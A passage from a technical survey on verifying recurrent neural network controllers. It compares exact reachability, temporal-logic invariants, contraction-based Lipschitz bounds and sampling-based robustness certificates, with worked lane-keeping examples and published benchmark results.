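| 8 | 2 (14 s) | 17 (11 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

Star sets did much better on most of the larger memories, but the tighter version could be slow when the network had a second recurrent layer. With four units in each layer, its average time rose from 0.07 seconds at five steps to 509 seconds at 20.

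RnnVerify's higher counts in the first two rows may not reflect valid proofs. Jacoby and colleagues reported that all 25 inputs were robust on the small network at every horizon up to 20 steps. Using exact star sets, Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 at 20 steps. When they raised the allowed error from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still classified every input as robust.

The two groups may have checked slightly different claims. Tran and colleagues describe testing that no class overtakes the top one, whereas Jacoby and colleagues considered only the runner-up. This difference might explain some of the 12 counterexamples, but it does not explain well why the answers stayed the same when the error limit was a hundred times as large. The reasoning behind the invariant is valid, so any fault probably lies in the program or the solvers it calls. Jacoby and colleagues noticed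 numerical instability in those solvers on a few queries. The 180-step query ran on the disputed small network, so it is better evidence of RnnVerify's speed than of that network's robustness.

### Hybrid zonotopes and a learned plant

A hybrid zonotope is an ordinary zonotope with added switches, which can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that link the switches to the error terms. A single hybrid zonotope can therefore represent a set made of many separate pieces. Zhang and Xu use hybrid zonotopes to compute exact reachable sets for a recurrent controller in a closed loop.

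Each uncertain ReLU adds one switch, four error terms and three equations. Nine uncertain units could produce 512 pieces as star sets, but a hybrid zonotope describes them with nine switches. Checking whether the set touches an unsafe region means solving a mixed-integer program, and in the worst case the number of switch settings the solver has to try grows exponentially with the number of switches. Zhang and Xu can limit the number of switches by approximating the units that have the smallest triangles with those triangles, which makes the set larger but the check easier.

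The method stores the starting state and the state at step t as a pair. The engineer can fix the allowed starts to find every state the system can reach, or fix an unsafe region to find every start that leads into it. When a proof fails, the engineer can therefore get a list of dangerous starting conditions.

Zhang and Xu's main example is two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 memory units models the carts, and another with 8 imitates an existing controller. The exact sets extend to step 5, 0.4 seconds after the start, when nine units are uncertain. Zhang and Xu report no running times, so the example shows that the method works on a small loop but not how far it scales.

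The proof covers a loop between two neural networks. To apply it to the physical carts, an engineer would have to bound the difference between the carts and the network that models them. In Zhang and Xu's equations, this network receives only the control forces. It therefore has to hold the carts' motion in its hidden state, which starts at zero even if the carts are already moving. The controller receives the modelled position and speed without error, so the reachable sets allow for uncertainty about where the carts start, but not for sensor noise or an attack.

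### Tracking the vehicle and the memory together

A simple example shows how much a proof can lose when the verifier bounds the vehicle's state and the controller's hidden state separately. Consider a car that is d metres from the centre of its lane, with one control step per second. The controller stores the last measured offset in its hidden state h and moves the car back by half of the stored value:

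d_{t+1} = d_t − 0.5·h_t

h_{t+1} = d_t

Suppose the car starts within one metre of the centre and the controller has already measured its position, so that h_0 = d_0. The next offsets are 0.5·d_0, 0, −0.25·d_0 and −0.25·d_0. The car never gets more than one metre from the centre.

If the verifier keeps only separate ranges for d and h, it has to allow for a car one metre to the left whose memory records one metre to the right. The controller would then push the car further left, to 1.5 metres. This combination never occurs, but allowing for it makes the bound on the offset grow to 2, 2.75, 3.75 and 5.1 metres over the next four steps.

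The joint calculation also proves that the offset stays within one metre at every later step. After four steps, d and h both equal −0.25·d_0, which lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is back in one of the allowed starting states. The states possible at the start and after each of the first three steps therefore include every state the loop can ever reach.

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gives the first sound algorithm for proving that a system with a recurrent controller, or agent, always stays in a safe region when its environment is non-deterministic. The environment is everything the agent acts on, and it is non-deterministic if the same action can have several possible results, for example because of wind. The algorithm finds every action that the agent could take after any sequence of observations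 from the region, and checks that none of these actions can move the system out of it.

This check pairs every action with every position in the safe region, including pairs that the agent's memory rules out. It would therefore fail on the lane example. Hosseini and Lomuscio's paper is a three-page abstract without experiments, so it doesn't show how often this matters in practice.

### Properties that hold for unlimited time

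Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, combine the environment's state with the network's hidden state. They write the claims to be proved in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For a car, a claim could be that it "always" stays in its lane or "eventually" returns to the centre.

Their method can settle every claim with a fixed horizon, given enough time, as long as linear pieces describe the network and its environment. Claims without a time limit are undecidable in general, but three techniques can settle some of them:

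| Technique | "Always" | "Eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| Check a limited number of steps | Can disprove | Can prove |
| Find a run that repeats a state before reaching the target | Cannot settle | Can disprove |
| Find an invariant | Can prove | Can disprove |

A finite search can prove that a system eventually reaches its target if every possible run does so within, say, 20 steps. The same search cannot prove that the system always stays safe, because a violation might come at step 21, so a safety claim with no time limit needs an invariant.

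Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. The first search begins with the allowed starting states and adds the states reached at each step until no new ones appear, as in the lane example. The second begins with every combination of environment and hidden state and applies the update until all the remaining states are safe. It then has to check only the early steps from the actual starting states. If it succeeds, it also solves the problem of the unknown hidden state, because after those steps the result holds for any hidden state the network could have had.

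The search for repeated states, as printed, is flawed because it compares the whole set of states at one step with the sets at earlier steps and treats any overlap as proof that some run loops. Suppose a car starts either one or two metres from its target and moves one metre closer at each step. If it starts two metres away, after one step it is at the other possible starting position, so the sets overlap even though both runs reach the target. A sound search has to show that a single run repeats a state. The flaw affects only claims that a system fails to reach its target, not proofs that it succeeds.

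Hosseini and colleagues ran their tests on small control tasks from a standard library. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping the pole's angle below a limit and the cart within one unit of the centre. They report proofs that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units does this forever. The proofs took 5 to 12 seconds for angle limits between 4.5 and 18 degrees. A policy with one layer of 16 units failed at every limit.

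Some details of the successful proofs are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. For three of the four limits, Hosseini and colleagues report that the search from all possible states succeeded at a depth of one. The algorithm as printed can do this only if every state in the environment satisfies the limits from the outset. But the ranges they give, up to 24 degrees for the pole and 4.8 units for the cart, exceed the limits. Their claim that the policy keeps the pole balanced forever therefore needs an independent check.

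Running times were also erratic. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, the verifier found an invariant at 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds but timed out at 10,000 seconds for both 6 and 18 degrees. A proof at 4.5 degrees already covers the wider limits, so the timeouts came from the solver's search rather than the policy. In a test of an "eventually" property, which required a pendulum to swing upright, one query took 2.4 hours and three of the twelve timed out.

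The largest policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units and controlled a simulated lunar lander in wind. The claims to be proved concerned the lander's tilt at a fixed step. RNSVerify took more than two hours for five steps and timed out for six or more. The 2023 method took 23 to 37 minutes for ten steps, and the 2025 method took 7 to 9 minutes. Much of the improvement comes from first running a fast bound calculation to find which ReLU units are certain to be on or off, then passing that information to the exact solver.

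Hosseini and colleagues say their framework can accommodate LSTMs, but their experiments use plain recurrent networks. Jacoby and colleagues left gated networks to future work, as did Tran and colleagues. So none of these experiments tests the gate products that made bounds loose for LSTMs.

### What the proof assumes about the sensor

A closed-loop proof needs a rule for what the controller observes in each state. Hosseini and colleagues use a known function that turns the environment's state into a few numbers. For example, the policy receives the lander's horizontal and vertical position, its angle, and whether each leg touches the ground. They also approximate the physics, which involves sines and cosines, with piecewise-linear functions. For the proof to cover the original equations, an engineer would have to bound the approximation error and include it among the possible results of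 each action.

No such function exists for a camera on a road. The image depends on the car's position, but also on the light, the weather, the road surface and every other vehicle in view. An engineer can instead assume that a perception system measures the offset from the lane centre with an error of at most ε. In the lane example, the memory update becomes

h_{t+1} = d_t + δ_t, with |δ_t| ≤ ε

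If each error is at most ε, all past errors together can never shift the car by more than about 1.67ε, however long it drives. With ε = 10 centimetres, that is about 17 centimetres. This guarantee covers both noise and attacks. The worst errors change sign every four steps, in time with the car's swing from side to side, whereas a steady error of 10 centimetres eventually shifts the car by only 10 centimetres.

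The closed-loop proof assumes that the perception error stays within the limit, but does not establish that it will. If the perception system mistakes the next lane for the car's own on a single frame, the error might be 3.5 metres, which would push this car 1.75 metres to the side. The proof would not cover that case. To justify the limit, the engineer needs either a proof about the perception network or a statistical estimate from tests. An estimate from sampled drives can also narrow down which hidden states occur, but the final guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence.

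If the perception system is itself recurrent, its error on one frame can depend on earlier frames. The engineer can still assume a limit of ε at every step, but has to justify it for every hidden state that perception can reach. Including the perception network in the closed-loop proof would avoid this assumption, but the proof would then also have to track the network's hidden state. In the recurrent top-down methods that Monninger and colleagues surveyed, this state is a map of the scene. A map of 200 by 200 cells with only one number per cell has 40,000 components, whereas the lander's policy has 64 memory units.

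## Guarantees from stability and Lipschitz bounds

A recurrent network is contracting if any two runs with the same inputs converge. Proving this lets a verifier bound the difference between a clean run and a disturbed one, from any starting state and for as long as the vehicle drives, without working out which hidden states the network can reach.

### A bound for all time

Let e_t be the length of the difference between the two hidden states at step t. Suppose that each step multiplies an existing difference by at most q, which is below 1, and that an input error of size at most δ adds at most cδ. Then

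e_t ≤ q·e_{t−1} + cδ

Applying this repeatedly gives

e_t ≤ q^t·e_0 + cδ(1 + q + … + q^{t−1}) ≤ q^t·e_0 + cδ/(1 − q)

If both runs start from the same state, their difference never exceeds cδ/(1 − q). With q = 0.9, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.1, whether the errors come from noise or an attack.

The effect of the starting state fades quickly. In a tanh network with 64 units, two states can be at most 16 apart. With the same inputs and a contraction factor of q = 0.9, that distance falls below 0.0005 within 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 frames a second.

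For a plain recurrent network with tanh or ReLU units, q can be ‖W_h‖ and c can be ‖W_x‖, so ‖W_h‖ < 1 is a sufficient condition for contraction. It is not a necessary one. Take

W_h = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5]

The recurrent weight matrix has a norm of about 2.1, but errors still shrink toward zero because the second unit halves its own error at every step and receives nothing from the first. A verifier can prove this by multiplying the second unit's error by eight before measuring the length of the error vector. Each step then multiplies this weighted length by at most 0.64.

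In ordinary length, a difference may still grow before it fades. The definition that Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) give in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* allows for this with a constant K:

‖h_t^a − h_t^b‖ ≤ K·q^t·‖h_0^a − h_0^b‖

In the example, K is 8 and q is 0.64. If each input error adds at most δ to the state, the bound is 8δ/(1 − 0.64), or about 22δ, although the true worst case is below 9.2δ.

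Control engineers express the same idea more generally as incremental input-to-state stability. A network has this property if, for any two starting states and any two input sequences,

‖h_t^a − h_t^b‖ ≤ β(‖h_0^a − h_0^b‖, t) + α(largest input difference so far)

Here β falls to zero as t grows, and α rises continuously from zero as the input difference grows. The bound cδ/(1 − q) is a simple case of α.

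### Conditions for gated networks

Gates make the condition stricter. For the GRU update h_t = (1 − z_t)·h_{t−1} + z_t·g_t, the difference between two runs with the same inputs is

Δh_t = (1 − z_t)·Δh_{t−1} + z_t·Δg_t + Δz_t·(g′_t − h′_{t−1})

where the primes mark values from the second run. The last term appears because a different state also produces a different gate value. If states and candidates lie between −1 and 1, the bracket is at most 2. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so Δz_t is at most u/4 times the old difference, where u measures how strongly the state affects the gate (the largest row sum of the absolute recurrent weights).

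Suppose that the candidate changes by at most κ times the old difference, with κ below 1, and that the gate never falls below z_min. Measured by the largest component, each step then multiplies a difference by at most

q = 1 − z_min·(1 − κ) + u/2

With z_min = 0.2, κ = 0.5 and u = 0.1, this is 0.95. But to keep half of a hidden cyclist's signal for three seconds, the gate must fall to about 0.0115. The condition then requires u below 0.023, so the stored state can hardly influence what the network keeps.

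An LSTM with forget gates up to 0.99 can hold cell values up to 100, and any change in the forget gate is multiplied by those values. Even if the state affects only the forget gate, the same calculation requires the corresponding u to be below 0.0004. Hamelbeck and Schiffer cite published stability conditions for GRUs and LSTMs. An LSTM that fails such a condition may still be stable, because the calculation assumes that every term takes its worst value at once.

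Since an ordinary GRU need not be contracting, *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) introduces a "Contracting GRU", which adds a pull towards zero to the update:

h_{t+1} = h_t + s·(−α·h_t + r_t·n_t)

Here s is a small step size, α is a constant, r_t is a gate and n_t is the new candidate. The pull must be stronger than the feedback through r_t and n_t.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

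Revay and colleagues designed the recurrent equilibrium network (REN) so that every setting of its trainable parameters gives a contracting network. In this report's symbols, the update is

h_{t+1} = A·h_t + B_1·w_t + B_2·x_t + b_h

w_t = φ(C_1·h_t + D_11·w_t + D_12·x_t + b_w)

The output y_t is a weighted sum of h_t, w_t and x_t plus an offset. The vector w_t holds the values of inner neurons. It appears on both sides of its equation because these neurons take one another's values as inputs, and the network uses the values that satisfy this equation. If D_11 has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, a program can calculate the neurons one after another. A REN can therefore contain a deep feedforward network within each time step.

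To guarantee contraction, the weights must make a certain matrix M positive definite, which means that vᵀMv is positive for every non-zero vector v. Revay and colleagues build M as XᵀX plus a small positive multiple of the identity, which is positive definite for every X. Training adjusts X, and a formula recovers the network's weights from the blocks of M. For a network with a single recurrent weight a, setting a = tanh(θ) would work similarly, because a then lies between −1 and 1 for every θ.

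Ordinary gradient descent can train such a network, and the guarantee holds even if training stops early. According to *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), the contraction condition also ensures that the equation for w_t has exactly one solution.

The designer can also choose a gain L. For two runs from the same starting state, over any horizon,

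√(Σ‖Δy_t‖²) ≤ L·√(Σ‖Δx_t‖²)

If every input error is at most ε, the root-mean-square output error is at most Lε over any run. The error in a single output can exceed Lε, because the bound applies to the run as a whole.

Revay and colleagues measured the cost of this limit on recordings from an F-16 fighter jet, in which a shaker vibrated one wing and three accelerometers measured the response. Networks with about 118,000 parameters had to predict the accelerations. The table gives results for RENs whose inner neurons have no loops:

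| Chosen gain limit | Highest gain found by attack | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

RENs are contracting even without a chosen gain limit, and those with loose limits or none had slightly lower test error than an LSTM of similar size. The accuracy loss therefore came from the tight gain limits. The network's design also affects accuracy, since an earlier contracting network from the same group had an error of 24%. One attack on the F-16 models showed that the LSTM and a plain RNN both had gains of at least 290.

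At a limit of 10, the attack reached 88% of the guaranteed maximum, so the guarantee was not very loose. Such a guarantee is much easier to achieve when the designer builds the limit into the network than when a verifier has to find one afterwards.

### Faster and invertible versions

Solving for the inner neurons makes RENs slow. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces them with a feedforward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A linear system feeds this network and receives its output. The design keeps the linear system's gain around this loop below 1, so any difference between two signals shrinks each time it goes around.

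Across five tasks, R2DNs ran 14.5 to 45.7 times as fast as RENs. They were slightly less accurate at predicting the F-16 vibrations and classifying small colour photographs, but better at estimating hidden states. Barbara and colleagues tested only contracting versions, without a chosen gain limit, so it is still unknown how such a limit would affect the performance of R2DNs. The feedforward part of an R2DN can be a convolutional network, the usual type for images, which is difficult to build into a REN while keeping the guarantees.

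*State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) shrinks a REN's state while keeping its guarantees. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) adds a lower limit on sensitivity, so that different inputs must produce measurably different outputs. Such a network has an exact inverse of the same type.

### The cost on a robot arm

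Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues (2026), in *BoBDeLaN*, tested a REN with a gain limit of 0.5 on a real robot arm that picked up dumbbells of 3 kg and 2 kg. The network estimated the effect of the unknown load from recent measurements. A model predictive controller, which simulates possible future movements and picks the best command, then used the estimate. For comparison, they ran an LSTM behind the same noise filter. The table gives errors as a percentage of those from a controller with no learned correction:

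| Measure | REN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, no added disturbance | 78% | 45% |
| Velocity error, no added disturbance | 88% | 149% |
| Error in the estimated torque, no added disturbance | 33% | 62% |
| Velocity error, with added disturbance | 116% | 665% |

The REN placed the arm less accurately than the LSTM in normal use, but it moved the arm more smoothly and was far more robust to oscillating errors added to the torque signals. In simulation, the REN's position error was also larger for loads like those in training (45% against 28%), but both networks had a 33% error for heavier loads.

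The encoders differ in architecture as well as in the guarantee, so the comparison does not isolate how much the constraint reduces accuracy. The disturbance also favoured the REN, because the added errors oscillated at 5 and 10 Hz and the LSTM was most sensitive near 5 Hz on recorded data. Still, in this test the constrained network was clearly less accurate on position but more resistant to disturbance.

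### Bounding a network after training

Hamelbeck and Schiffer start with a trained network and calculate an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Their method, RNN-SDP, unrolls the network and uses the fact that the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1. If the input to an activation changes by Δs and its output changes by Δh, then

Δh·(Δs − Δh) ≥ 0

A one-step network y = tanh(w·x) shows how this helps. To prove that Δy² ≤ ρ·Δx², it is enough to prove the stronger claim

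Δy² − ρ·Δx² + 2·Δy·(w·Δx − Δy) ≤ 0

because the added term is never negative. The left side equals −(Δy − w·Δx)² + (w² − ρ)·Δx², which is never positive if ρ is at least w². The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most |w|.

For an unrolled network, RNN-SDP adds a similar term for each activation and computes the multipliers that give the smallest ρ. This is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. The resulting bound, √ρ, covers only the final output, so Hamelbeck and Schiffer repeat the calculation for every sequence length up to the horizon.

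They tested the method on 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. For comparison, they used gradient ascent to search for the most sensitive inputs. The certified bound was less than 1% above the search result for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences. Because the search may have missed the worst case, the bound may be tighter than these figures suggest. Testing ten million random pairs of inputs produced lower estimates, and the gap widened as the sequences grew longer.

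Using the known range of the inputs tightened the bound by only 1.1% on average. The tanks were simulated, and training had pushed ‖W_h‖ below 1 in every network, so the result is only weak evidence about a large LSTM in a car.

### Errors after a restart

The networks were most sensitive over short sequences. RNN-SDP's bound includes errors in the initial hidden state, which have little time to fade in a short sequence. With q = 0.9, up to 59% of an initial error remains after five steps.

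A model predictive controller restarts its model for every new prediction. If it estimates the hidden state wrongly each time, the error never has time to fade, even in a strongly contracting network. A bound that assumes a fixed starting state does not account for this error.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer write that the REN framework does not account for such errors. Its general guarantee does include a term for different starting states, but the simpler statement of the gain omits that term because it assumes equal starting states. An engineer who often restarts a REN therefore needs the general guarantee.

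### Stability as a training target

Penalizing instability during training is simpler than building contraction into the weights. Hamelbeck and Schiffer added a steep penalty whenever ‖W_h‖ exceeded 1 and stopped training only once it was below 1. The penalty alone does not guarantee stability, but a final check of the weights does.

Lechner and colleagues used a different penalty in 2020 for the recurrent part of a robot controller, a linear system whose state changes continuously. Such a system is stable if all the eigenvalues of its state matrix have negative real parts. The Gershgorin circle theorem locates them without calculating them. Each row of the matrix defines a disc, centred on the diagonal entry, whose radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries, and every eigenvalue lies in at least one disc. For

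[−2, 0.5; 1, −1.5]

the discs cover −2.5 to −1.5 and −2.5 to −0.5 on the real line. Both lie entirely below zero, so errors fade. The largest error in any component shrinks by at least half every 1.4 seconds if time is in seconds.

The discs can also reach above zero for a stable system, such as [−1, 3; 0, −1], so a penalty based on them may rule out useful networks. In Lechner and colleagues' tests on real and simulated robots, their penalty improved linear models enough to match nonlinear recurrent networks. This is encouraging for control, but it does not show that the penalty would suit an LSTM, whose Jacobian changes with every input.

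### Do stable networks forget too fast?

Contraction erases old information along with old errors. Keeping half of the hidden cyclist's signal for three seconds requires q to be at least 0.9885. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.9885 increases the error limit cδ/(1 − q) from 10cδ to 87cδ. The designer can reduce c to compensate, but the network then responds more weakly to each new frame.

In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt proved that a feedforward network with a limited window can closely approximate a stable recurrent one. Stability may therefore remove the main advantage of recurrence, which is long memory. In their experiments, stable networks still often matched unconstrained ones on standard sequence tasks, which suggests that many tasks need less long memory than critics of stability might assume. The clearest exception was language modelling, where stable LSTMs did worse.

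Later results support both sides. Barbara and colleagues trained contracting networks to classify images from 784 or 1,024 pixels read one at a time, but they compared these networks only with each other. They also cite findings that large linear recurrent models need built-in stability to avoid diverging on long sequences. But Engelken's networks learned to link causes to effects across longer gaps when he pushed some Lyapunov exponents towards zero, where contraction is weakest. The F-16 results favour contraction, but vibrations die away naturally, so predicting them does not require the kind of memory a vehicle controller needs to keep track of a cyclist it can no longer see.

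A less restrictive option is to require contraction only within certain regions of the state space. Zhang and Xu point to research on such conditions. The latch h_t = tanh(2·h_{t−1}) cannot contract everywhere, but any state above 0.5 stays above 0.5, and each step shrinks the difference between two such states by at least 16%. The same holds for states below −0.5. A guarantee for one region holds as long as no input pushes the state out of that region.

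### Stable networks in an unstable loop

Contraction of the network alone does not make the vehicle safe. Consider a car d metres from the centre of its lane, with a controller that averages its measurements:

d_{t+1} = d_t − 1.2·h_t

h_{t+1} = 0.5·h_t + 0.5·d_t

The controller's memory is strongly contracting, with q = 0.5, but the car swings from side to side, and the swings grow by about 5% per step. After 50 steps they are roughly 11 times as large. Here the delay from averaging causes the instability. If the controller used the current offset instead of the average, the update would be d_{t+1} = −0.2·d_t and the car would quickly settle.

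If the vehicle and the controller both have finite gain and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable. This test does not apply to the car above, because a constant steering correction moves the car further and further sideways, so its gain is not finite.

Revay and colleagues avoid this problem for linear systems by adding the network to a controller that already keeps the system stable. That controller predicts each measurement, and the network receives only the prediction error. The network's commands affect the real system and the prediction equally, so they cancel out of this error. The network therefore gets no feedback from its own actions, and any contracting network leaves the loop stable.

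This argument requires an exact linear model. Revay and colleagues also wanted commands in their example to stay between −5 and 5, but the training method enforces that limit only for sampled disturbances. Schulze and colleagues state that their bound for the robot arm does not guarantee closed-loop stability or accurate tracking.

Even in an open loop, a valid bound may be too large to be useful. Changing every value in a full-HD colour frame by one grey level out of 255 produces an error with a Euclidean length of about 9.8. If the steering angle can change by up to 0.1 degrees per unit of length, the bound is about 1 degree for an error in one frame and nearly 10 degrees for errors in 100 frames. The designer can require a smaller gain, but this would also limit how strongly the car steers in response to a real bend.

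## Guarantees from sampling

The proofs so far analyze a network's weights, and they become slow or loose as the network grows. Sampling only requires running the network, so it works on networks too large for those proofs, but the resulting certificates are statistical.

### A vote among noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to turn any classifier into a more robust one. A program makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the classifier's most common answer across the copies.

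Suppose the network has two possible answers, "cyclist" and "no cyclist", and gives the answer "cyclist" on a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The vote then stays the same for every input error with a Euclidean length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the certified radius is 0.5.

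In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud around the input. An input error moves the cloud without changing its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap. A classifier that labels almost all of the old cloud "cyclist" must therefore give much of the new one the same label. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat, perpendicular to the error, and 2 standard deviations from the old centre. An error of length 0.3 moves the centre 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 standard deviations closer to the boundary, leaving it 0.8 away. At least Φ(0.8), or 79%, of the noisy copies therefore still get the label "cyclist".

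This argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so gates and hidden states cause no extra difficulty. However, p has to be estimated. For each image, Cohen and colleagues ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies and calculated a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. Certification took 110 seconds per image. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

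A vote without a certificate needs far fewer copies. Voting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, but the vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of images. This is still too slow for a camera at 20 frames a second, and a recurrent network would also need a separate hidden state for each noisy copy. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies computing time as the method's main weakness.

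The certificate does not apply if the car runs the original network without the vote. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate without attacks to about 65% for every policy tested. The paper therefore uses the certificate only to check how smoothly a policy responds, and keeps the unsmoothed policy for deployment.

### The cost of a long sequence

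To certify a recurrent network this way, an engineer can treat all N frames as one long input. The radius then limits the error over the whole sequence, so a radius of 0.5 over 100 frames allows only 0.5/√100 = 0.05 per frame if the error is spread equally. In a full-HD colour image, an error of 0.05 spread evenly changes each colour value by about 1/200 of a grey level.

A network that averages its inputs can avoid this loss. Suppose it reports the sign of the average of N readings, all equal to m. An attacker who shifts all the readings equally must shift each by m to change the answer, which takes a total error of m√N. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing certifies the exact radius for linear classifiers like this one, so the whole-sequence radius grows with √N and the allowance per frame stays at m. Because the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, the engineer has to raise σ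 along with √N, but averaging removes the extra noise. A network that must react to a cyclist within one or two frames cannot average over many frames.

### Attackers who adapt

In the standard proof, the attacker chooses the error before the program draws the noise. On the road, an attacker could learn something about the noise in the first frame by watching how the car steers after it, and could then push the second frame in the direction the car steered. The proof then fails because the error in the second frame depends on the noise in the first, so the distribution of noisy sequences is no longer a shifted copy of the original distribution.

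*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves a guarantee that covers such attackers. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, and the trained network is called the policy. Policy smoothing adds fresh noise to each observation and runs the policy on it once, without a vote, so it needs almost no extra computation.

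The guarantee concerns the outcome of a whole run rather than each action. If a yes/no outcome, such as reaching the destination, has probability at least p without an attack, then under any attack with a whole-run budget B its probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the same calculation as for a single image. Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly, then work backwards from the last step. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the length of the remaining error, not on how the attacker divides it between steps. The proof therefore moves the remaining error to earlier steps until all of it falls on one number in the first frame. The attacker then has no earlier noise to react to, so the standard argument applies. A real attacker might do more damage by waiting for a critical moment, but the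 bound still holds.

The theorem allows the policy to have memory, so it covers recurrent networks, but the tested policies used short windows of recent frames. Kumar and colleagues ran each smoothed policy 10,000 times on simple control tasks and video games. In pole balancing and one round of Pong, the guaranteed average reward under any attack was higher than the reward an unprotected policy earned under attack.

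Longer runs weaken the guarantee. Suppose that σ = 0.2, that an attacker can add an error of length 0.02 to every frame, and that the car succeeds on 99% of runs without an attack:

| Steps | Time at 20 frames a second | Budget B | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 s | 0.2 | 91% |
| 400 | 20 s | 0.4 | 63% |
| 900 | 45 s | 0.6 | 25% |

Kumar and colleagues obtained a useful certificate for a single round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, but not for a full game, in which a player needs 21 goals to win. The bound allows for the possibility that one early error ruins every later reward, but in Pong an error in one round has little effect on the next.

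In much of driving, too, a mistake on one bend rarely matters ten minutes later. An engineer could certify short stretches separately, but each certificate would have to cover every combination of the car's position and the network's hidden state that an attack on the previous stretch might produce.

### Total reward and a single collision

Earlier methods certified each action separately, so they gave no useful guarantee about the total reward if even one action could change under attack. Kumar and colleagues certify the total directly. They estimate how often it exceeds each possible value, apply the formula above to each estimate, and combine the results into a lower bound on the average total reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the same theory to certify average reward.

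Readers can infer little about any one drive from an average. Suppose a perfect drive earns 100 points and a crash earns none. A guaranteed average of 95 is consistent with every drive losing five points for rough steering, or with one drive in 20 ending in a crash.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a score that gives more weight to bad outcomes:

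(1/β)·ln(average of e^{βX}), with β below zero

Here X is the total reward of a run. With β = −0.05, the policy that always earns 95 still scores 95, but the one that crashes on one drive in 20 scores about 57. In the experiments, training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified score, but too much made the policy overly cautious and lowered the score.

The formula of Kumar and colleagues also applies to the outcome "no collision during this run". If, without an attack, one run in 1,000 ends in a collision, an attack with B = σ can raise the rate to at most about 18 in 1,000. If the original rate is one in a million, the limit is about one in 11,000. This bound is more relevant to safety than a bound on reward, but it cannot guarantee that a particular drive will be free of collisions.

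### Sampling the hidden states that a policy reaches

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Marzari and Marchesini, uses sampling to deal with the unknown hidden state. Its method, RNN-ProVe, takes a fixed situation, such as a robot beside an obstacle, and estimates the share of possible hidden states that would make the policy choose a bad action. The method works in three steps:

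1. During training, record which hidden states occur in each situation.
2. Train a classifier on these records to judge whether a hidden state is feasible, meaning that the policy could have it in that situation.
3. Draw hidden states at random from their full range, discard those the classifier rejects, and run the policy on the rest.

The third step gives the violating share, which is the percentage of accepted states that lead to a bad action.

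Marzari and Marchesini tested GRU policies that steer through a grid with obstacles and see only the neighbouring cells. For comparison, they adapted POPQORN's bounds to calculate the violating share without random sampling, and also tried sampling without the classifier. The table gives RNN-ProVe's results with one million draws, of which the classifier accepted 11% to 13%:

| Grid | Hidden units | Bound-based tool | Sampling without classifier | RNN-ProVe |
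|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% (216 s) | 23.9% | 1.42% (0.03 s) |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.0% (1,051 s) | 21.2% | 13.4% (0.02 s) |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | No result in 45 min | 4.9% | 0.79% (0.02 s) |

RNN-ProVe's times exclude the time spent training the classifier. Without the classifier, most of the sampled states were ones that could never occur, which made the policies look much worse. On the largest grid, RNN-ProVe's stated margin of error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true share could be as high as 3.4%.

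The bound-based tool used the same classifier in these tests, so its agreement with RNN-ProVe supports the sampling but not the classifier. The smallest grid provides a better check because Marzari and Marchesini could determine its feasible states exactly. With those exact states, the bound-based tool gave 1.44%, almost the same as with the classifier.

### Why the exact share is hard to compute

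Calculating the violating share exactly is the counting problem that Marzari and Marchesini proved #P-hard. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, rather than only deciding whether one exists, as in NP. Counting is at least as hard, because the count shows whether there are any solutions.

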